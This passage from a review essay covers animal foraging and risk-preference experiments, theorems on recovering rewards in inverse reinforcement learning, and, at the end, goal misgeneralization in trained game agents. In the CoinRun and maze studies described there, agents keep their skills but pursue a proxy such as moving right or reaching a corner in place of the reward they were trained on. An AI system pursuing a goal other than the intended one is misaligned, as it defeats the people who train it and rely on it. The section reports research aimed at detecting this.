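The two-option results are also puzzling, because the pigeons leaned toward two deliveries after 55 seconds over four after 60, while the short-sighted rule and Mazur's formula (with *K* at 1) both predict the opposite. Habit may be part of the reason, since every bird had just finished the condition where the smaller reward took only 5 seconds.

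The pigeons may also have been avoiding a light. Leaving the patch lit a white key that meant 40 seconds without food, and animals will often work to avoid such a signal even when avoiding it gains them nothing. The pigeons were slower to peck the key for leaving even when it was the only one available. The jays, by contrast, did not see their signal until they had hopped to another perch. Removing the white light from the pigeons' task would separate the two explanations. Without it, pigeons that had been avoiding the signal should begin to leave when leaving is the better choice, while pigeons that stay wherever they last found food should keep staying.

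## Preferences carried from one task to another

Most animals avoid variable amounts of food or are indifferent to them, but in computerized gambling tasks, rhesus macaques usually prefer a variable amount of juice to a fixed amount equal to its average. Someone who had watched thousands of these gambles might expect the same monkeys to prefer variable food sources wherever they fed.

### Macaques out of the chair

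Eisenreich, Hayden and Zimmermann (2019), in *Macaques are risk-averse in a freely moving foraging task*, tested this with three macaques in a cage about 3 meters on each side, with a juice station in every corner. The first press of a station's lever gave 2 milliliters (ml) of juice, and each further press gave 0.125 ml less than the one before. The station refilled once the monkey moved to another. Two stations followed this schedule exactly. At the other two, each press randomly gave 1 ml more or 1 ml less. In a later "rich" setting, the basic schedule doubled, starting at 4 ml, but the variable stations still added or subtracted 1 ml.

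The monkeys showed no preference for entering either kind of station, but they differed in how long they stayed. The table gives the average number of presses before leaving:

| Monkey | Steady, standard | Variable, standard | Steady, rich | Variable, rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9.1 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 11.3 |
| K | 10.0 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Y | 10.7 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 5.9 |

In the standard setting, all three left the variable stations about one press earlier. They weren't doing this to get more juice. A losing press could not take juice away, so once the regular drink fell below 1 ml, the variable stations gave slightly more on average.

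Monkeys C and K had earlier done a gambling task while sitting in a chair, where they chose the riskier option 67% and 66% of the time when both options had the same average payoff. Eisenreich and colleagues fitted a utility function to each monkey's behavior in both tasks, assuming that *x* ml of juice is worth *x*^α. A monkey seeks risk if α is above 1 and avoids it if α is below 1. C's exponent was 2.28 in the chair and 0.55 in the cage, and K's was 3.63 and 0.74. For C, an even chance of 2 ml or nothing is worth a sure 1.48 ml using the chair exponent, but only 0.57 ml using the cage exponent.

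Neither exponent explains why monkey C stayed 2.6 presses longer at the variable stations in the rich setting, because no exponent below 1 can produce a preference for variation. An exponent of 0.55 makes an even chance of 1 or 3 ml worth a sure 1.88 ml, so C should still have disliked the variation, though less than when there was less juice.

The reversal is well supported only for monkey C. The reported *P* values are one-tailed, so they count only differences in the expected direction. With two-tailed tests, the difference would be significant for C and K in the standard setting, but only for C in the rich setting. Every monkey also did the rich setting second, so practice may have contributed.

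The chair and the cage differed in many ways besides the monkeys' freedom to move. In the chair, the largest drink was 0.24 ml, a new gamble appeared about every three seconds, colored bars showed the odds, and the monkey chose between two options instead of deciding when to leave one. The preference did not transfer, but the comparison can't identify which of these differences was responsible.

Heilbronner and Hayden (2013), in *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*, suggested three causes of macaques' risk-seeking: tiny stakes, gambles repeated in quick succession, and odds learned from experience. Xu and Kralik (2014), in *Risky business*, changed several of these conditions. They used pieces of food instead of juice, larger rewards, fewer trials and a wider spread of outcomes. Their macaques still preferred the risky option unless the safe one had a higher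 average. Since the preference persisted despite some large changes, tiny stakes are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Xu and Kralik suggest that monkeys may simply choose the option with the largest possible payoff. That rule can't explain the behavior in the cage, because monkeys following it should have stayed longer at the variable stations in both settings.

### New gambles on a familiar screen

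Preferences have transferred best when experimenters changed the payoffs and little else. Genest, Stauffer and Schultz (2016), in *Utility functions predict variance and skewness risk preferences in monkeys*, estimated utility functions for two macaques from gambles with two equally likely outcomes. They began with a gamble between 0.1 and 1.3 ml of juice and found the sure amount that the monkey chose as often as the gamble. The utility of that amount must be halfway between the utilities of the two outcomes. They repeated this with narrower gambles above and below that amount, then drew a curve through the resulting points. In both monkeys the curve grew steeper up to about 1 ml and flattened above it, so the monkeys should seek risk with small drinks and avoid it with large ones.

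They then tested the curves on gambles with three equally likely outcomes. The two gambles in each row below have the same average, 0.6 ml, and those in the lower row also have the same variance:

| Gamble the curve favors | Alternative |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6 or 1.0 ml | 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 ml |
| 0.32, 0.42 or 1.06 ml | 0.14, 0.78 or 0.88 ml |

Both monkeys preferred the gambles on the left. When one monkey was offered larger drinks, in the range where its curve was flattening, it switched to the less variable gamble, as predicted. The curves also predicted the sure amounts that the monkeys would accept in place of the new gambles. Adding a gamble's variance or skewness (lopsidedness) to the model didn't improve its predictions.

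This is a success, but the new choices were similar to the old ones. The monkeys, juice, joystick and style of display were the same, and all the outcomes in the table fall within the range used to fit the curves. The monkeys also chose inconsistently. When two gambles differed in only one outcome, they took the better one in a little over 60% of trials, so the curves predict average preferences much better than single choices.

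A model of learning in honeybees passed a somewhat harder test in 2001. Each bee visited two scented dishes, and the model assumed that the pull of each scent, *V*, changed after every visit by

change in *V* = β(λ − *V*)

where λ is the value of the reward the bee has just found, or zero if there was none, and β is the learning rate. The stronger a scent's pull relative to the other's, the more often the bee chooses it. Researchers had estimated the values of different rewards from ten earlier experiments, and then used them to predict the choices of new bees.

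One dish always held 5 µl of sugar solution, and the other held 30 µl on one visit in six and was otherwise empty. The averages were equal, but the bees preferred the steady dish. When the researchers swapped the two schedules, the bees changed their preference faster than the model predicted. The researchers therefore raised the model's learning rates to 0.08 for when attraction to a scent was increasing and 0.06 for when it was decreasing, and kept those rates for the remaining experiments.

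In the next experiment, the variable dish held 30 µl on two visits in six, which made its average twice that of the steady dish. The model's prediction follows from balancing gains against losses. If a dish pays off on a fraction *p* of visits, its pull settles at around

*V* = 0.08*p*λ / [0.08*p* + 0.06(1 − *p*)]

With *p* at one third, this is 0.4λ, so the bee should prefer the steady dish if a 5 µl drop is worth more than 40% of a 30 µl drop. The fitted values implied that it was, and the bees preferred the steady dish, although it gave them half as much. The model also correctly predicted that the bees would prefer a dish that held 60% sugar solution half the time to one that always held 15%.

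Here the model predicted a preference for less food in one experiment and for more variation in another. An observer who had labeled the bees "risk-averse" after the equal-average test would have mispredicted the last experiment. But these bees foraged in the same apparatus as the earlier ones, for kinds of rewards the researchers had already used.

A utility function fitted to an animal's choices between gambles can fail to predict its choices when no chance is involved. Bujold, Seak and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in rhesus monkeys*, fitted utility functions to two macaques' choices between gambles and sure drinks, and separately to their choices between two sure drinks that differed by at most 0.06 ml. They reasoned that the more reliably a monkey picks the larger drink, the more steeply its utility is rising at that amount. The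 function from the gambles was strongly curved, while the one from the sure drinks was nearly straight. The gamble function barely predicted choices between sure drinks, with correlations of about 0.1 in each monkey. The correlations for the other function were 0.44 and 0.48, but it had been fitted to those same choices.

Part of the trouble is that an animal's choices about gambles depend on how it treats odds as well as how much it values juice. Suppose a monkey values every drop equally but treats an even chance as if it were 60%. It will be indifferent between a sure 0.30 ml and an even chance of 0.5 ml or nothing. An observer who assumes it judges odds correctly will conclude that the first 0.30 ml has the same utility as the last 0.20, and will expect the monkey to tell large drinks apart more reliably than small ones, when it will actually do equally well with both. When Bujold and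 colleagues allowed for distorted odds, the utility functions estimated from gambles and from choices between sure drinks came closer together but still differed significantly.

Even a utility function that works for gambles may be valid only for the amounts a monkey is used to. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* reports that fitted functions changed little for weeks while the range of rewards was stable, then shifted after the experimenters changed the range. Their shape reflected the smallest and largest rewards of the preceding weeks, including ones no longer on offer. Genest and colleagues, however, found little sign of this adaptation when they re-estimated their curves using narrower ranges.

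### One cup or several

Lacombe, Brocard and colleagues kept the payoffs the same but changed how they presented the gamble (*Rationality and cognitive bias in captive gorillas’ and orang-utans’ economic decision-making*, 2022). Five orangutans and three gorillas chose between a safe cup, which always hid two pieces of food, and a risky option. In the single-cup task, the risky option was a single cup that was sometimes empty, and the apes had to learn how often from repeated trials. In the multiple-cup task, they saw the experimenter take a reward and hide it under one of up to four identical cups, so they could judge the odds from the number of cups.

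When the averages were equal, the gorillas had no significant preference in the single-cup task. The orangutans had none in their early sessions but became risk-averse in later ones. With several cups, the apes took the risky option in 75% of trials with vegetables and 81% with grapes. Lacombe and colleagues consider several explanations, including that the apes may have found it hard to resist a large reward they had just seen, or may have come to think of it as theirs to lose.

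But part of the difference may come from the number of risky cups. An ape picking at random would choose the risky option 50% of the time when there was one risky cup, 67% when there were two and 75% when there were three. The equal-average trials in the multiple-cup task used two or three, so comparing the apes' choices with 50% exaggerates their taste for risk. When that task had only one risky cup, the cup was certain to hold the reward, which was usually larger than the safe one, yet the apes chose it only about half the time.

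The apes took the risky option more often when its reward was larger and less often when there were more risky cups, so they weren't choosing purely at random. Random picking would have made them choose it more often when there were more risky cups. Lacombe and colleagues also found that gorillas favored the left cup and orangutans the middle cups, which were always risky. An experimenter could remove this problem by offering as many safe cups as risky ones, each safe cup hiding two pieces of food.

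The two tasks also differed in how the apes found out the odds. Heilbronner and Hayden (2016), in *The description-experience gap in risky choice in nonhuman primates*, examined this difference within a single task. Rhesus monkeys chose among gambles, some with odds signaled on the display and others with odds the monkeys had learned from earlier choices. When the chance of winning was between 20% and 80%, they took more risks on gambles with learned odds. A preference measured with signaled gambles would therefore underestimate how often the same monkeys would accept learned ones.

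The apes showed the opposite pattern, taking more risks when they could see the odds. Given the problem with the cups, it is too early to attribute this difference to species. The distinction between signaled and learned odds is also less clear in animals, because nobody can explain the signals to them. *The description–experience gap* points out that monkeys learn what the signals mean from the outcomes of many trials.

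### Food first met when hungry

A preference can also depend on how hungry the animal was when it learned about an option. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Alejandro Kacelnik and their colleagues reported in 2004 that starlings preferred a food source they had learned about when hungry over an equally good one they had learned about when better fed. In 2006 Lorena Pompilio, Kacelnik and Spencer Behmer found the same in desert locusts.

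Animals would carry preferences from one task to another if they remembered how much a food improved their condition rather than how much food there was. Suppose that a pellet improves a hungry starling's prospects by 3 units and a well-fed starling's by 1. If the bird uses a green key only when hungry and a red key only when well fed, it will remember each pellet from green as worth 3 units and each pellet from red as worth 1. Even if red gives two pellets, worth 2 units in total, and green gives only one, the bird will prefer green and get half as much food.

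In the wild, such a memory would rarely make a bird choose the poorer source. A bird that visits both sources at every level of hunger will remember an average value for each, and the source with more food will have the higher average. The preference for the poorer source appears only because the training tied each source to one level of hunger.

An observer who didn't know about that training could easily infer the wrong goal, because a bird that gives up food to peck a green key seems to value the color green. Training the bird on both keys at the same level of hunger would distinguish the two explanations. A bird that likes green should still choose it, while one that remembers how much it benefited from each key should choose whichever gives more food.

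Differences in hunger can also make animals look irrational. Economists usually expect a consistent chooser who prefers A to B to still prefer A when a worse option, C, is added. Schuck-Paim and her colleagues found that adding a poor option changed starlings' choices between two others. But a person can be told about option C, while a bird has to spend time feeding from it and may end up hungrier. The effect appeared only when the birds' energy state differed between the two sets of options. The same check would be worth making in the hummingbirds whose preference reversed when a third kind of flower was added.

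Hunger at the time of choice influences preferences separately from hunger during training. Houston and Rosenström cite evidence that hunger or thirst changes risk preferences in mice and humans. To tell the two influences apart, an experimenter has to vary hunger during training and hunger during the test independently.

### Changes that spared the prediction

The cases can be sorted by what changed between the measurement and the test:

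| What changed | Animals and new task | Did the earlier preference carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Macaques, gambles with more outcomes | Yes |
| Payoffs | Honeybees, other amounts and frequencies | Yes, after one correction to the learning rates |
| Payoffs and type of food | Macaques, larger food rewards | Yes, in direction |
| Payoffs, with no element of chance | Macaques, two sure drinks | No |
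| Presentation and how animals learned the odds | Apes, several cups | No, though the number of cups inflates the difference |
| How animals learned the odds | Macaques, learned instead of signaled odds | Only partly |
| Range of recent rewards | Macaques, new range of drinks | No |
| Hunger during learning | Starlings and locusts, equally good foods | No |
| Nearly everything | Macaques, stations in a cage | No |

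The most successful predictions were for new payoffs in a procedure the animals already knew, so they give little reason to expect a fitted utility function to work in a different procedure. Another reason for doubt is that blue jays chose differently when the same rewards came in patches.

Most of the failures don't show that the animal's goal had changed. For example, a single goal can explain the starlings' choices once the description of the task includes hunger during training. The macaques in the cage are harder to explain because so many conditions changed at once that nobody yet knows which ones the description needs to include.

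## Theorems on recovering a reward from several environments

A goal inferred from an animal's behavior in one task can fail to predict its behavior in another, even if the animal's actual goal never changes, because the first task may not have provided enough information to identify that goal. Theorems of inverse reinforcement learning establish which rewards an observer can rule out by watching an idealized agent in one, two, or more environments. They assume the observer already knows the agent's options and how it chooses among them.

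### Why one environment is not enough

A policy specifies what an agent does in every state. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is the best one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for a reward *R* that depends only on the state. For every action *a*,

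(*P*₀ − *P*ₐ)*V* ≥ 0, where *V* = (*I* − β*P*₀)⁻¹*R*

*P*₀ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, *P*ₐ holds the probabilities if the agent takes action *a* instead, and *I* is the identity matrix. *V* lists the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. The condition requires that no single departure from the policy leads, on average, to better states.

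A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because *V* is then zero too. It makes all policies equally good, so it fits any behavior and predicts nothing. Observing behavior in more environments can't rule it out, so Amin and Singh require a method to recover the reward only when the agent cares about something.

Less trivial rewards can also fit equally well. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest route to square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps square *y* is worth a little as well and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no distance. Watching the agent for longer in the original grid can't show which is right, but adding walls can. Suppose the new walls put *y* 4 steps away and *x* 11 steps away, and the agent goes to *y* and stays there. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 20%, *y* must be worth at least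 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of what *x* is worth.

### Differences between rewards that do not matter

Some differences between reward functions don't affect behavior in any environment. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number only changes the units. Adding a constant *c* to the reward in every state adds *c*/(1 − β) to every policy's total, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The constant has to apply to all states, including being dead, because a positive constant added only while the agent was alive would make it more cautious.

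Other differences between rewards don't affect behavior in one environment but can in another. Suppose that a bird on a perch can take a seed worth 5 units, which ends the trial, or fly to a patch and eat there one step later. Flying is worth −1 unit, eating is worth 10, and a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. The trip is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 units, so the bird flies. It would behave the same way if it got 8 units from the flight itself and nothing from eating. More generally, flying could be worth −1 + 0.9*k* and eating 10 − *k*, for any *k*, and the trip would still be worth 8 units.

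Computer scientists call this kind of change potential shaping. Its general form is

new reward = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *v*(*s*) − β × (average of *v* over the next states)

where *v* can give each state any number at all. Now suppose that a door blocks the patch on half of the flights, and that a blocked flight ends the trial. A bird that values eating should take the seed, because the trip is now worth only −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.5 units. One that values the flight should still fly. The averages in the formula depend on the environment, so two rewards that are equivalent in one cage may not be equivalent in another.

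*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for an agent that chooses with a certain kind of noise in a fixed environment, the only remaining ambiguities are potential shaping and the reward for events that never happen.

Behavior in one environment may also fail to distinguish rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. If half of all flowers are full, a bee that gets 2 units from a full flower and none from an empty one averages 1 unit per visit, the same as a bee that gets 1 unit from any flower. If three quarters are full, the averages are 1.5 and 1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that when behavior in the original environment doesn't distinguish such rewards, the inferred reward may lead to the wrong behavior once the transition probabilities change. Because of potential shaping, the inferred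 reward may also lead to the wrong behavior for an agent with a different discount factor.

### An observer who can build any environment

Amin and Singh show that these ambiguities can be resolved. They assume that the agent always acts optimally, that its reward depends only on the state, and that the observer sees the agent's whole policy and can set every transition probability.

The observer first looks for the best state by pairing up the states and letting the agent choose, within each pair, whether to stay put or move to the other state. One experiment can test all the pairs at once and eliminate half of the candidates. A similar series of eliminations finds the worst state.

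The observer then offers a choice in each remaining state. The agent can stay there forever, or it can accept a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability *α* and to the best state otherwise. The observer raises *α* if the agent accepts and lowers *α* if the agent refuses. Each experiment halves the possible range of the indifference point, and the observer can adjust *α* separately for every state.

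With 16 states, this takes 15 experiments: four to find the best state, four to find the worst, and seven to place the others within 1% of the range between them. With 1,024 states it takes 27, because the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

The experiments that adjusted one of two options until a starling or monkey chose them equally often used the same idea. But nobody can offer a starling a gamble between the best and worst possible permanent conditions. The method also requires the agent to weigh probabilities correctly, and macaques seem not to.

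When an observer must choose from a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh also recommend a greedy method, which picks for each experiment the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards. They prove that this method comes close to the best guarantee possible with *n* experiments, while using only a logarithmic factor more than *n*. Their simulations used 10 × 10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. An observer who used only one maze, even the best of 100 random ones, misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

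### Two environments and a noisy agent

An agent that always takes the best action conceals how much better that action is. An agent that sometimes takes the second-best one reveals more, if the observer knows how its errors arise. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(*Q*/λ)

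*Q* is the total value of taking the action, including everything expected afterward, and λ is a known noise level. If λ is 1 and the agent chooses walking 73% of the time and flying 27%, walking is worth 1 unit more than flying. A split of 95 to 5 implies a difference of about 3 units.

These differences still combine immediate rewards with later ones. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards consistent with a policy π in one environment are exactly those of the form

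*r*(*s*, *a*) = λ ln π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − β × (average of *v* over the next states)

for any choice of *v*. With ten states and three actions there are 30 unknown rewards. The choice probabilities provide only 20 independent numbers, since they must add up to 1 in each state, so ten numbers remain free.

If the same agent acts in a second environment, its reward must satisfy a second formula of this kind, with a different *v*. Setting the two formulas equal gives 30 equations in 20 unknowns. When the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. If the equations contradict one another, no reward fits both policies and at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Watching the agent under two discount factors can work as well as watching it in two environments.

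*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned "differ enough" into a condition that is easy to check. For *n* states, the matrix of coefficients must have rank 2*n* − 1 with two environments and 3*n* − 1 with three, where the rank is the number of independent equations. One degree of freedom always remains because adding a constant to the reward never affects behavior.

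They also found a case in which no number of environments is enough. If part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, the observer can't recover the full reward. A bird may enjoy sunshine, but an observer can't tell how much from its choices if nothing it does makes the sun come out. This is the same kind of cancellation that hid the danger shared by walking and flying.

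Predicting behavior requires less than recovering the full reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with two environments gives the right policy in a third if and only if watching the agent in the third would not narrow down the reward further. They tested this on a grid where wind pushed the agent. The reward was never identifiable, but after four environments with different wind patterns, a fifth did not narrow it down further. The inferred reward then led to the right behavior under a new wind pattern, even though it differed from the true reward by more than a constant.

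### Two unknown weights

Observers can also reduce the number of unknowns by assuming the reward is a weighted sum of a few known quantities. In a simulation of a company's investments, Rolland and colleagues could not identify a separate reward for every state and action, but they recovered the exact reward after assuming it depended on three such quantities.

A forager with two unknown weights shows what the rank condition requires. Suppose that it values an option at

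value = energy gained − *a* × energy spent − *b* × time

Walking for food uses 10 J and takes 40 seconds, while flying uses 30 J and takes 20 seconds. An experimenter adds food to the flying option until the forager chooses both equally often, which happens when flying brings in 30 J more. Flying uses 20 J more and saves 20 seconds, so

20*a* − 20*b* = 30

Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. The table shows three of them. For each pair, it also shows the predicted extra food that flying would need in two other environments. In one, the experimenter doubles the energy and time that each option takes. In the other, walking takes 60 seconds and nothing else changes.

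| Weight on energy, *a* | Weight on time, *b* (J/s) | Original environment | Everything doubled | Slower walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 30 J | 60 J | 30 J |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 J | 60 J | 20 J |
| 3 | 1.5 | 30 J | 60 J | 0 J |

Doubling everything gives 40*a* − 40*b* = 60, which is twice the original equation. The observer can already predict this result, so confirming it teaches them nothing about the weights. The slower walk gives an independent equation. If the forager is indifferent there at 20 J, then 20*a* − 40*b* = 20, and the only solution to both equations is *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5.

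Two independent indifference points are enough to find the weights, but a third can show that the formula is wrong. Two equations in two unknowns nearly always have a solution, whether or not the forager adds up its costs in this way.

The amounts of food matter too. If both options always gave the same amount, as they did for the starlings that walked or flew, the right side of every equation would be zero. The observer could then find the ratio of *a* to *b* but not their sizes. The ratio would be enough to predict whether the forager walks or flies, but not how much food would make it leave its perch.

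### Environments that are barely different

Even when the equations are independent, a small measurement error can make the estimate of *b* very inaccurate. If walking took 42 seconds instead of 60, the forager in the example would be indifferent at 29 J. An experimenter who measured 28 J would conclude that *b* was 1 instead of 0.5. With the 60-second walk, the same 1 J error would change the estimate only to 0.55.

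*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which a reward recovered from two environments that satisfy the rank condition can fail badly in a third. The agent is rewarded for being in one of two states. In the first environment, its actions have no effect on its next state. In the second, a single action in one state has a slight effect. The two environments satisfy the rank condition however slight this effect is, but the agent's choices are close to random in both, so a reward with the opposite sign fits them almost as well as the true one. In a third environment, where the agent can control where it goes, the reversed reward leads to very poor behavior.

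They replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle *θ* that measures how differently the two environments constrain the reward. If the inferred reward fits the behavior in both to within an error *e*, the loss from using it in any other environment is at most

constant × *e* / sin²(*θ*/2)

When the angle is small, shrinking it tenfold makes this bound about a hundred times larger. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward inferred in a single environment transfers approximately to environments close enough to it. But the constants in these theorems can be so large that a guarantee would require an extremely close fit. In simulations with up to a million demonstrations from each of two agents, they found that transfer improved as the two environments became more different.

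### Choosing which environments to use

Observing an animal or a human expert often takes more resources than changing the environment, so the choice of environments matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grids with the same features in different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid works in both, but learning only in the second leaves several possible rewards, some of which fail in the first.

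In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose each new environment by how much they expect it to reveal about the most uncertain parts of the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the agent's noise level is known. After an initial period in which they try every environment in turn, their upper bound on the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. This rate does not depend on how many environments are available.

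A second error can remain in environments outside the available set. It comes from aspects of the reward that affect behavior there but not in any of the observed environments. More demonstrations can't reduce it.

Villin and colleagues trained several methods on 100 simulated demonstrations and tested them in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst loss in value, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training set. In the "evenly different" sets, all the environments differed by similar amounts, while in the "unevenly different" sets some were much more alike than others.

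| What the method learned from | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, most informative environments | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copied behavior, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Choosing environments carefully helped most when some of them were nearly redundant. More surprisingly, in the last two rows, a reward inferred from one environment did worse than copying what the agent had done there.

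The selection method often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. In an open maze with blocked goals, the agent wandered at random, which showed that it valued all the ordinary squares equally. A foraging experiment could do the same by removing the food and testing whether the animal still prefers one perch, or one kind of movement, to another.

### Goals and planning errors

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into behavior. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without that knowledge. They call the procedure that turns a reward into a policy a planner, and prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and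 output the observed policy.

Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. A starling that picks the option with the highest net rate may want energy and be good at getting it, or it may want to starve and be consistently wrong about how to do so. Observing it in more environments doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same behavior in every environment. Whatever policy someone chose on the agent's behalf, that policy would be at least half as bad as the worst possible one under some reward consistent with the agent's behavior.

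Preferring the simplest explanation can't separate the starling that wants food from the one that wants to starve. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward, and reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to that length. Some absurd explanations are also about as simple as any can be, such as a planner that just follows the observed policy, paired with a reward of zero. They argue that a sensible account of a person's goals and biases would be more complicated, since it would have to specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate or wine.

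One reply is that the theorem is correct but this last step is doubtful. A sensible account may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behavior, because human behavior is complicated too. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal arguments against this, and they call their claim a conjecture. Another reply is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which few people believe, since physicists could put the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and have almost no laws.

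These replies weaken the case that simplicity favors absurd explanations, but they don't resolve the problem of reversed signs. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which goals and mistakes are reasonable, and can't get them from behavior alone. Natural selection is a good source of such assumptions for ecologists, because a lineage of birds that wanted to starve would have died out. It helps much less with humans, whose goals clearly differ from reproductive success.

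The problem also matters less for prediction than for understanding. An ecologist predicting what the starling will do at the next feeder can use either the sensible description or its reverse, since both predict the same behavior. But explanations that divide behavior between goals and errors in other ways, and are not exact reverses of each other, can make different predictions, as steep discounting and a misjudged wait did for impatient animals.

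### How foraging animals break the assumptions

The theorems require the same reward in every environment, and foraging animals can break this assumption without changing their goal. If each food reward in the starling experiment held 500 J and flying used 50 watts, a bird that maximized its net rate of energy gain would value a second at 200 J when flights took 2 seconds, but at only 12.5 J when they took 8. An observer who assumed that time had a fixed value would find no pair of weights that fitted both treatments. The value of avoiding danger also varies, as it did for guppies on different diets.

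Adding variables to the state can sometimes restore a fixed reward. For example, a junco that cares only about surviving the night has a fixed reward if the states include its energy reserves and the time of day. But 100 levels of reserves and 50 times of day make 5,000 states, even without any information about food, and the rank condition then applies to all of them.

The observer must also know the environment's dynamics and costs, and for honeybees the cost of carrying nectar is still uncertain. The theorems further assume that the agent knows the dynamics, but a monkey that underestimates the wait after a drink is in effect solving a different problem from the one the experimenter specified.

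The assumption that the observer knows the animal's decision procedure fails most clearly. Starlings averaged the separate rates for each item, and pigeons seemed to stay wherever they had just found food. Villin and colleagues and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour both extend their guarantees to agents that are not quite optimal, but with an extra error that grows with how much the agent loses. For a starling whose decision rule reduces its food intake, recording more trials would not remove this error.

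A wrong estimate of the noise is less serious. In the equations of Cao and colleagues, doubling the noise parameter λ doubles every inferred difference in reward, and predictions stay the same if the observer keeps using the doubled λ. The error matters if the animal is noisier in one environment than in another, because the observer would then mistake a difference in attention or practice for information about the reward.

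These theorems therefore don't establish that inverse reinforcement learning works on animals. Amin and Singh compared their agent to a mouse looking for food pellets, but all the agents in their experiments were simulated, as were those in the experiments by Rolland and colleagues, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Villin and colleagues. Nearly all of these agents satisfied the assumptions by design. The experiments don't show whether a reward inferred from a real animal can predict its behavior in an environment not used for fitting.

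The closest evidence in the foraging literature comes from simpler models fitted to choices. Utility functions predicted macaques' choices between new gambles, but discount rates failed to predict when macaques would leave a patch. The Kyoto team that inferred rewards from worms' movements could run a more direct test by fitting the reward on one temperature gradient, keeping it fixed, and predicting the worms' tracks on a steeper gradient where a rival reward predicts different tracks.

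## Tests of what trained AI systems pursue

Computer scientists can test transfer directly in a program that has learned to play a video game. They know what reward it received in training, so they can move the reward and see whether the program follows it.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10, for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue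 something other than the reward it learned from.

At least three goals fit what the agent did in training, and two changes to the levels separate them:

| Candidate goal | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere | Coin elsewhere, end wall lets the agent through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Stops at the wall |
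| Move right | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Passes through the wall |

The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and passed through it every time, so moving right is the best of the three descriptions. Inspecting the program's critic, the part that estimates how much reward is still to come, would have suggested the wrong description. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

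Counting coins would also have misled an observer, by suggesting that the agent had a fairly strong interest in them. The trained agent in *CoinRun* (2023) got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A coin often lies on the way to the right, so an agent trying to go right is almost as likely to pick it up as an agent trying to get the coin.

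### A few levels with the coin elsewhere

Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the agents' tendency to skip the coin, and doing it in more levels reduced that tendency further.

If an agent that ignores coins still runs into 55% of the moved ones, it misses the coin in 45% of the random levels. Those levels are only 2% of the total, so by moving right the agent would lose about 0.9% of the available reward. An equally small loss of efficiency may have been too little for natural selection to correct in honeybees, but here it was, surprisingly, enough to change what the agent learned.

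*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins placed anywhere in it.

A maze task required more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to that corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, which surprised them. Perhaps going to the corner first barely delayed the mouse when the cheese was always nearby. Whatever the reason, the 2% figure from CoinRun doesn't show how much variation another task needs.

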